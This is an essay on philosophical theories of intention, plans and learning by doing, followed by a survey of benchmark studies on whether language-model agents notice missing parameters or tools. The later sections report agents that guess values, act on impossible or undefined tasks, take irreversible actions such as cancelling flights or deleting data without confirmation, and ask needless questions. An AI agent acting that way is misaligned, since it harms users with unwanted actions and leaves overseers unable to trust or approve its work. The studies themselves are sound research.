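The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* describes people as planning creatures, who settle on plans that guide what they do later and coordinate their activities over time. A cook who merely wants to make bouillabaisse may go on weighing it against roast chicken, but one who intends to make it treats the matter as settled and doesn't reconsider without a reason.

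Such plans are usually partial. The cook has settled what to make and when, but not how. Bratman holds that a rational agent must fill in its plan over time, at least as far as it believes necessary at each point. On Monday the cook only needs to leave enough time to find out how to make the dish. If the fishmonger closes on Friday evening, the cook must know by then which fish to buy, but can find out later how long to simmer them.

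Bratman also requires an agent's plans to be consistent with its beliefs, so an agent would be irrational to intend to cook bouillabaisse while believing that it won't. But the agent doesn't have to believe that it will succeed. In an example from his 1987 book, a cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but, knowing how absent-minded they are, isn't confident that they will.

Marušić and Schwenkler defend a stricter view in *Intending is Believing*, on which intending to do something just is believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. This rules out the cyclist's intention, but it doesn't require a recipe either. The cook can believe on Monday that they will make bouillabaisse on Saturday without knowing what goes into it.

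### Pollack's definition of a plan

Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986) uses Bratman's distinction between a plan as an abstract structure, like the sequence of actions a STRIPS program finds, and a plan as a state of mind. In her example, someone plans to find out how Kathy is feeling by calling the hospital and asking for her room. Kathy has already gone home, so the plan will fail, but the caller still has a plan because they believe it will work.

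Grosz and Kraus summarize Pollack's definition as four attitudes. An agent has a plan to do α if there are acts β₁, ..., βₙ such that:

1. The agent believes that performing these acts would amount to doing α.
2. The agent believes that it can perform each of them.
3. The agent intends to perform each of them.
4. The agent intends to do α by performing them.

All four attitudes are about particular acts. An agent can't intend β₁ without having β₁ in mind, so it needs a complete list of acts before it has any plan. As in the lottery example, there must be a particular list that the agent believes would work, and believing that some list would work is not enough.

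This suited Pollack, who wanted to build a program that answers questions from people with mistaken plans. Suppose a user of a computer mail system wants to stop Tom from reading a file, and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. If the system has no such setting, the user is wrong to think they can do this. If Tom is the system manager, permissions don't affect him, and the user is wrong to think the setting would stop him. A helpful answer depends on which mistake the user has made.

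The example also shows that a plan can list every act and still leave out how to do one of them. The user asks because they believe that setting the permissions is possible but don't know how to do it. The plan satisfies Pollack's definition, which cannot represent it as unfinished.

Her formal definition also covers only "simple" plans, in which doing each act amounts to doing the next. For example, typing a command may amount to deleting a message. Reading a combination does not amount to dialing it, so the definition does not cover even John's plan to read the combination and then dial it.

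### Planning to find a recipe

Grosz and Kraus wanted to cover agents that start with only part of a recipe, or none. Leaving out times and context, their definition of intending to do something is:

```
Int.To(G, α) ⇔
   if α is basic-level:  G believes that it can do α, and is committed to doing it
   otherwise, either:    G has a full plan for α
              or:        G has a partial plan for α, and
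                         a full plan for completing that partial plan
```

The recipe in a partial plan may lack some or all of its steps. The agent must then believe that a recipe exists and have a full plan for finding it. If Kate intends to make an appetizer, for example, she may plan to call her mother for a recipe, to look in a cookbook, or to choose between these later. Grosz and Kraus require only that she not be "at a complete loss" about how to find one.

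The plan for *completing* the partial plan must be full. Otherwise, the agent could have a partial plan for completing its partial plan, a partial plan for completing that one, and so on, and never be committed to doing anything in particular. This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds because the plan can be quite general. A computer agent meets it if it is committed to running one of its planning procedures.

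Grosz and Kraus illustrate the definition with a bicycle that Kate buys unassembled, in a box with instructions. Her plan might develop like this:

1. Kate doesn't know any of the steps. She believes that the instructions are complete and that she can follow them, and she knows how to read them, so she has a full plan for finding a recipe. She is also committed to working out the rest. By the definition, she already intends to assemble the bicycle.
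2. She reads the instructions and learns that she has to attach the front fork, the wheels and the chain. She now has a *potential intention* to do each of these things, meaning that she is considering it but has not yet checked it against her other commitments.
3. She checks. She decides to attach the fork and the wheels herself, and to pay Dan to attach and lubricate the chain. She now intends to do her own part and to pay Dan, and intends *that* Dan be able to do his.
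4. Attaching a wheel is itself a complex act, so she needs a recipe for that too. She goes on until each of her own tasks, including paying Dan, comes down to things she can simply do, such as turning a nut.
5. She now has a full plan. It doesn't have to include Dan's recipe for the chain.

In practice, planning and acting overlap. Kate may attach the fork before she reads how to attach the wheels, and Grosz and Kraus note that agents usually have a full plan only after they have carried out part of it. A plan can also become less complete, as when Kate learns that Dan is away and has to reconsider who will attach the chain.

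Her beliefs about her own ability become more specific as the plan develops:

| Kate's attitude to an act | What she must know or plan | What she must believe about her ability |
|---|---|---|
| She is considering it | nothing about the steps | There is some recipe by which she could do it. |
| She intends it, with no recipe yet | how to find a recipe | She can do, or get someone else to do, every step of the recipe she finds. |
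| She has a full plan | a recipe down to basic-level actions | She can do each basic-level action that falls to her. |

The difference between having a partial plan and intending to act is the commitment to complete the plan. Dan may know a recipe for lasagna and be considering each of its steps without having decided to work out the details. He has a partial plan for lasagna but doesn't yet intend to make it.

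The condition in the middle row of the table is strong, because it requires Kate to be confident about steps she has not yet read. Grosz and Kraus concede that it is too strong to require agents to believe they will succeed in whatever they intend. They would prefer to require a belief that success is likely enough, but had not found a suitable way to compute that likelihood.

Requiring an agent to have a way of finding a recipe excludes very little. A mathematician who starts on an open problem can always plan to think about it and read what others have tried. If the mathematician doubts that this will produce a proof, Grosz and Kraus's definition implies that the mathematician doesn't intend to solve the problem, though they may intend to work on it. Bratman would allow the mathematician to intend to solve it, as long as they don't believe they will fail. His view fits better with how people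 talk about ambitious projects, while Grosz and Kraus's is safer for a team whose members rely on one another's intentions.

### Commitment without a recipe

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, start from the conditions under which an agent may give up a goal. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the theory, an agent has a *persistent goal* that P if it meets three conditions:

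- It has chosen that P will be true later.
- It believes that P is not true now.
- It will not give up this choice before it believes either that P is true or that P will never be true.

To intend a result is to have a persistent goal of having done something that brings it about. The agent must also believe, just before acting, that it is about to do something that will bring about the result. By this definition, Kate can intend that the bicycle be assembled even if she has no recipe and no plan for finding one.

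The theory is stricter about intentions to perform a particular action. To fulfill one, the agent must believe, immediately before starting, that it is about to perform that action. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that an agent that doesn't know every step in advance can't fulfill such an intention, even if it gets the result it wanted. Suppose the action is the whole sequence of steps by which Kate assembles the bicycle. If she reads and follows the instructions one page at a time, then before she starts she doesn't believe she is about to perform that sequence. Moore's rule for sequences is more lenient, since it lets John start reading the combination before he knows what he will dial.

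Singh also found that the theory makes persistence too powerful. If an agent has a persistent goal, is never wrong when it believes the goal has come true, and never comes to believe the goal is impossible, the theory implies that the goal will come true even if the agent does nothing about it. Under the theory, such an agent could learn the violin just by keeping the goal of learning it.

Creel and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of intention. Simplified, these are:

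```
Weak:    x has a persistent goal that ∃e (x has done e, and e brought about P)

Strong:  x has the weak intention, and
         ∃e Bel(x, x is about to do e, and e will bring about P)
```

A weak intention needs no plan. Creel and colleagues also assume that agents don't put things off forever, so an agent that keeps a weak intention and doesn't come to think the goal impossible eventually forms the strong one. The strong definition, like Pollack's, puts "there is" before "believes", so the agent must know the whole sequence.

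Neither definition describes Kate well when she is halfway through the instructions. She has more than a commitment, because she knows some steps and how to find the others, but she can't yet list them all. Grosz and Kraus's partial plans represent this state. Unlike Cohen and Levesque's definition, however, their definition of intending doesn't specify when she may give up.

### The puzzle of learning by doing

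Kate can get everything she lacks from the instructions, but a beginner on the violin also has to practice. Grosz and Kraus assume that agents can perform basic-level actions at will and are right about which actions these are. Their theory therefore does not cover actions that an agent can perform only sometimes, such as a beginner playing a clean note.

Practice raises a puzzle that goes back to Aristotle. People learn to cook by cooking, but to cook, they seem to need the very knowledge they are trying to get. Piñeros Glasscock, in *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, states a modern version as three claims that can't all be true:

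```
Learning:  while S is learning how to φ, S does not know how to φ
Practice:  learners sometimes intentionally do what they are learning to do
Know-how:  if S φs intentionally, S knows how to φ
```

His example is a novice who has watched an instructor make paella and has made it once with help. Now she cooks it alone. She often overcooks the rice or uses too little stock, but this time the dish turns out well. If she cooks it intentionally, then by the third claim she knows how to, and by the first she isn't learning to.

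One response is to deny that she cooked the paella intentionally. Her attempts fail so often that, while cooking, she arguably doesn't know that she is making paella. Anscombe's claim then implies that she isn't making it intentionally. Piñeros Glasscock rejects Anscombe's claim, and adds that the novice controls what she is doing. She would turn the stove on if she noticed it was off, and lower the heat if the rice began to burn. Davidson's desperate carbon copier can't make such corrections, because he doesn't find out how many copies he is making until he has finished.

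Setiya offers another solution by weakening the third claim. On this version, to do something intentionally, one must know how to do it *or* know how to do something by which one does it. The novice knows how to pour stock and stir rice, and she makes the paella by doing these things, so she doesn't yet need to know how to make paella.

This works for paella but not for basic actions, which people don't do by doing something else. Piñeros Glasscock imagines an actor practicing the characteristic frown of a historical figure. He often gets it wrong, but when he gets it right during filming, he seems to do so intentionally. Setiya could reply that the actor frowns by lowering his brows in a certain way, which he already knows how to do. But the same reply would have to work for every basic action that takes practice, including playing a first clean note on a violin.

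John Bengson and Marc Moffett suggest that a beginner needs only a "minimal power" to start practicing, and develops a different, "substantive" power through practice. Piñeros Glasscock objects that the difference is hard to explain without already relying on the idea of practice, and that the proposal obscures how the substantive power grows out of the minimal one.

His own solution is that know-how comes in degrees. A learner doesn't fully know how to do something, but intentional action requires knowing how only to some degree. A novice who knows how to make paella, but not well, can make it intentionally and still have something to learn. This seems the best solution, because it keeps what is plausible in all three claims and treats learning as one gradual process.

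It also raises the question of what comes in degrees. Pavese, who holds that know-how is knowledge of facts, suggests that the answers people know to the question of how to do something can be more or less complete and better or worse. These two measures distinguish the examples well. Kate's answer is incomplete when she is halfway through the instructions. The novice may know every step of the recipe but still have a poor answer, because she knows to add stock when the rice gets dry but not how dry it should be.

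Piñeros Glasscock doesn't think this is enough, because a learner also becomes better at carrying out the steps, and Pavese's account seems to treat that as separate from learning the facts. Know-how also isn't just an ability that grows with repetition, since research on expert performance suggests that people need more than repetition to improve. He proposes, only in outline, that practice gives people the concepts they need to grasp the facts. You can tell someone to press the lid of a medicine jar and then twist it, because they already have the concepts of pressing and twisting. A new cook has to learn what counts as sautéing by doing it, much as children have to practice multiplication before they really know what five times seven is.

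The solution by degrees also leaves open how much know-how is enough. Piñeros Glasscock says that people can't intentionally roll a six on a fair die because they don't know how to do it to any degree. But Ann knows how to dial and knows two of the three numbers of her safe's combination, so she seems to know to some degree how to open it. If she has only one attempt and guesses the last number correctly, the weakened claim no longer explains why she doesn't open the safe intentionally. He mentions that there may be a minimum degree of know-how for intentional action. A minimum could exclude Ann's guess, but it would have to be low enough to include the novice's paella, which may well be less likely to succeed than her guess.

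## Do language-model agents notice when a recipe or a parameter is missing?

A cook who doesn't realize that they need a recipe for bouillabaisse has no reason to look for one. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can have the same problem. People now use them to carry out tasks, often with instructions that leave something out.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software in order to act. A developer gives it descriptions of tools, which are functions that a program can run. When the model writes a call to a tool in the right form, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model is working from. A tool for buying shares might have this description:

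```
place_order(symbol, amount)
   symbol:  the stock to buy       (required)
   amount:  the number of shares   (required)
```

According to the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), the agent selects a tool and then fills in its arguments, here the symbol and the amount. If its plan is unclear, it may omit a required argument or make up a value and still treat the call as valid.

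In the formal theories' terms, the tool corresponds to an act-type and its arguments to parameters. If a user asks for 100 shares without naming the stock, the agent fails the identify-parameters condition. If it has no tool for trading, it fails the has-recipe condition, because it has no recipe that ends in actions it can perform. This mapping is an interpretation, since the studies below don't use Lochbaum's terms. It fits missing arguments better than missing tools, because an agent without a trading tool may be able to describe exactly how to buy shares. It lacks something closer to an ability, like the ski instructor who can explain a stunt but not perform it.

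### Complete and incomplete versions of one request

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) ranks models by how well they use tools. Some of its scripted conversations have both a complete version and one in which the user leaves out a necessary value at one point or a necessary tool is missing. By the leaderboard's definition, the model should then ask for what is missing instead of calling a tool.

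Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, selected 223 such pairs in which the request called for an action that changes something, such as placing an order or moving a file. They recorded whether a model attempted such an action and ignored calls that only look something up. Decision accuracy is the average of the percentage of complete requests on which the model acts and the percentage of incomplete requests on which it does not. A model that always acts or never acts scores 50.

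| Model | Acts when the request is complete (%) | Holds back when something is missing (%) | Decision accuracy (%) | Official score on the incomplete versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 32.7 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 58.7 |
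| deepseek-v4-flash | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 52.0 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 | 22.9 |

The models went ahead on between 22 and 48 percent of the incomplete requests. Liu and Han used another language model to classify the replies in which the models held back. It classified 86.5 percent of these replies as asking for the missing information or reporting that the tool was unavailable, and only 5 percent as written as if the work were done or the value known.

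Some models looked for the information before asking, much as a planner with knowledge subgoals would. Qwen3.8-Max held back on 149 incomplete requests, and on 132 of them it had looked something up first. When a user asked it to buy a stock without naming one, it checked the login, the balance and the user's watchlist. It then replied that the symbol was missing and that it should not guess on a trade it could not reverse.

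Going ahead without a tool is sometimes right, because there may be another recipe. If the tool for moving files is missing, a model can copy the file, check the copy and delete the original. In the missing-tool cases, only 5 of the 343 attempts called the missing tool, and the others used tools the model still had. Liu and Han replayed the attempts they could compare with the intended action, and found that 14 to 24 percent of each model's attempts had the same result. Counting these as correct raises every model's accuracy by one to three points.

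### When no tool will do

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tried to rule out such detours. They ran three strong models on a set of tasks and removed the tools that every successful run had used. People checked a sample of 283 of the resulting tasks and judged over 94 percent of them impossible.

Cheng and colleagues then tested nine models on 1,036 of these tasks. They instructed each model to judge whether a task was feasible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 still went ahead with 23.5 percent of the impossible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9 percent. On customer-service tasks with long chains of steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead 99.1 percent of the time. Because the models were instructed to check, these failures are not just due to a lack of prompting.

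Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning helps models notice what is missing. Cheng and colleagues found that models noticed missing tools more often when they reasoned at length before answering. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), however, reports that training models to reason better made them invent tools more often. Its tests include asking a model that has no tools, or only an irrelevant one, questions such as what time it is in a certain village.

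An agent may also notice a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes agents that had to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some canceled the flight, found no suitable seat, and then reported that the rebooking had failed. By Moore's rule for sequences, these agents were unable to carry out the plan, because they did not know that they would be able to rebook after canceling.

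The same study tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks covering eight kinds of reasons not to act. The reasons include missing parameters and insufficient tools, but also conflicting instructions and high stakes. A model got credit for a pair only if it acted on one version and declined or asked on the other, so a model that acted at random would score at most 25 percent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50 percent.

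### Gaps that appear during the work

In these tests, the agent can often see from the request and the list of tools that something is missing. Other gaps become visible only after it has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks of this kind, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Each task has three to five gaps. For example, an agent has to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database, but nothing in the task defines "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who gives the missing information only if the question is about one of the gaps.

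The table gives percentages for the SQL tasks first and the software tasks second. An agent passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with all information given | Passed when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about | Share of its questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 / 67.3 | 5.3 / 2.0 | 14.0 / 23.5 | 55.3 / 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 / 67.3 | 17.3 / 1.3 | 22.7 / 27.0 | 54.3 / 52.3 |
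| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 / 84.7 | 35.3 / 5.3 | 59.2 / 36.2 | 35.6 / 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 / 69.1 | 39.3 / 9.4 | 61.2 / 34.6 | 54.3 / 26.3 |

Pass rates make the agents look worse than the share of gaps they asked about does, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. An agent that asks about 60 percent of the gaps will still miss at least one in most tasks. But even the best agents missed about two gaps in five on the SQL tasks, and more on the software tasks. These models were current in early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

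Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks without access to the database, and the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 percent. So an agent can't always check its knowledge preconditions before it starts, and has to keep checking as it works.

Agents also use values before they have obtained them. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) classifies the failures of seven models on tasks where one tool's result is an argument to another. Depending on the model, 67 to 81 percent of the failures involved a value that no earlier call or input had supplied.

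What an agent does about a gap seems to depend on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares complete instructions with ones in which the goal, the context or a constraint was missing or ambiguous:

- **Goal.** Agents completed far fewer tasks, by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many stopped to ask for information.
- **Context**, such as which data to use. Agents used about 66,600 more tokens (the units of text that models process) without succeeding more often. A plausible reason is that they spent the effort finding and comparing data sources.
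- **Constraint.** Agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points.

Constraints are part of a recipe, so an agent that lacks one, such as keeping the heat low for hollandaise, has the wrong recipe. It gets no sign of this because a missing constraint, unlike a missing goal, doesn't stop the work.

### Failing to notice, and noticing without asking

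*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. An ambiguous request contains its competing meanings, so a careful reader can find them. An underspecified request states the problem clearly but leaves out something needed to solve it. Nothing in the wording shows the omission, so a model can assume a value without recognizing that it was missing.

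Identifying missing information can be hard even when only one fact is missing. *QuestBench* (2025) tests whether models can pick the question whose answer would make a problem solvable. OpenAI's o1-preview picked the right question for 91 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, but for only 50 percent of logic problems and 42 percent of planning problems.

Models sometimes act even when the gap is obvious. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with an unreadable placeholder but left the record of the agent's earlier actions. The model could either act or ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3 percent of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7 percent in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6 percent in a simulated online shop. Some models wrote that the task was missing and acted anyway. Trinh and colleagues found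 similar behavior in Claude Opus 4.6. In 45 percent of its failures in one category, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer without resolving the problem.

Lochbaum's theory covers agents that don't notice a gap in their knowledge. An agent that has assumed a value has no reason to ask for it, just as Carol has no reason to ask for John's address when she believes she has it. Lespérance and colleagues assume that an agent always knows when it doesn't know something, which is untrue of language-model agents. Neither theory explains an agent that recognizes a gap but continues the task without trying to fill it.

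### What makes agents ask, and what it costs

A one-sentence instruction can change how often a model acts on an incomplete request. When Liu and Han told gemma-4-31B-it to ask before guessing, it held back on 70.9 percent of incomplete requests, up from 59.2, and acted on 95.1 percent of complete ones, down from 97.8, so it gained more on the incomplete requests than it lost on the complete ones. When they told gpt-5.4 to act without asking, it stopped needlessly less often but guessed more often, and its decision accuracy hardly changed.

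The official leaderboard score of gpt-5.4 nevertheless rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points. The leaderboard doesn't score the turn on which something is missing, and its scripted user never answers questions, so a model that asks again later in the conversation fails. Tuning models to this score would train them to proceed even when something is missing.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, added a simulated user who answers questions. Only models that asked questions improved, by up to four points. The gains came from questions about what the user wanted, and the models almost never asked for permission. In 712 conversations that required an action such as deleting data or spending money, no model completed more than six with the user's confirmation for every such action. Asking permission is separate from knowledge preconditions, since an agent may know exactly what to do and still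 need approval.

Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues trained the model Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a further reward at the end of each task for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on SQL tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks, which suggests that it learned something more general than what SQL tasks usually leave out. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also uses rewards to train models to ask useful questions about software tasks.

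The penalty matters because, as *When2Call* (2025) reports, simply training on examples of when not to call a tool could make models overly cautious. Needless questions are already common. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, 44 to 74 percent of questions were irrelevant, depending on the model, although the simulated colleague counted any question as irrelevant unless it was about one of the planted gaps.

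Developers can also put a check between the model and its tools. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes verifying, before a call runs, that the tool exists and accepts the arguments given. This catches invented tools but not guessed values, since a stock symbol picked at random still has the right form. For missing tools, Cheng and colleagues had more success dividing the work between an agent that plans and one that executes. This cut the average rate at which agents went ahead with impossible tasks from 54.6 to 17.5 percent.

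### Do these systems know how to do what they do?

An agent that buys the right shares when it has the information it needs seems to know how to buy shares. Philosophers disagree about whether it literally knows how. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", roughly the ability to perform tasks. They leave open how far this includes "worldly" knowledge, the kind people have through a mental model of the world. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. On their view, a language model doesn't know how to do things any more than a map knows how to get to the station.

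Tools weaken this objection somewhat, because a system that can use them to place orders is an agent in the thin sense that planning researchers use. A critic can reply that know-how requires an agent with aims of its own, a claim the benchmarks can't confirm or rule out.

Broersen (2025) takes a middle position in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*. On this view, people may credit chatbots with knowledge because they answer so many questions correctly, but chatbots don't base their behavior on that knowledge. Broersen argues that more data and training won't fix this, because of the way developers train language models. Models that state that the task is missing and then go ahead fit this description well. But Trinh and colleagues' training with rewards made a model ask about more gaps, so at least this part of the connection between knowledge and behavior can be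 strengthened.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested the link between action and explanation directly. A language model proposed changes and predicted how each would work, in two kinds of tasks:

| Task | Changes that worked | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Making a program run faster by adjusting how a compiler translates it | 72% | 41% |
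| Choosing settings for training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler test, the model proposed a change to reduce how often the processor fetched data from slower memory. The program ran about 1 percent faster, but the number of fetches did not change. In a training test, the model correctly diagnosed why training had become unstable, but its remedy made the results worse. Chacón Sartori concludes that the model had know-how without knowledge of facts in the compiler tasks, and the reverse in the training tasks. The evidence covers only two kinds of tasks, and Chacón Sartori estimates that the percentages for explanations could be off by 10 to 15 points.

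The compiler model could be like Susie, who acts on her false belief about what annoys Joe, or like Billy the cyclist, who steers correctly but describes it wrongly. Its wrong explanation doesn't show which, because the explanation may not describe what determines its choice. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) offers a way to understand Billy's kind of knowledge in a language model. It applies the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, which a system can have without containing explicit rules, to what language models know about meaning.

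We can tell the two cases apart by changing the circumstances. On a machine where the old compiler changes no longer worked, a model like Billy would choose different ones regardless of the explanation it gave, while a model like Susie would keep choosing changes that fit its explanation.
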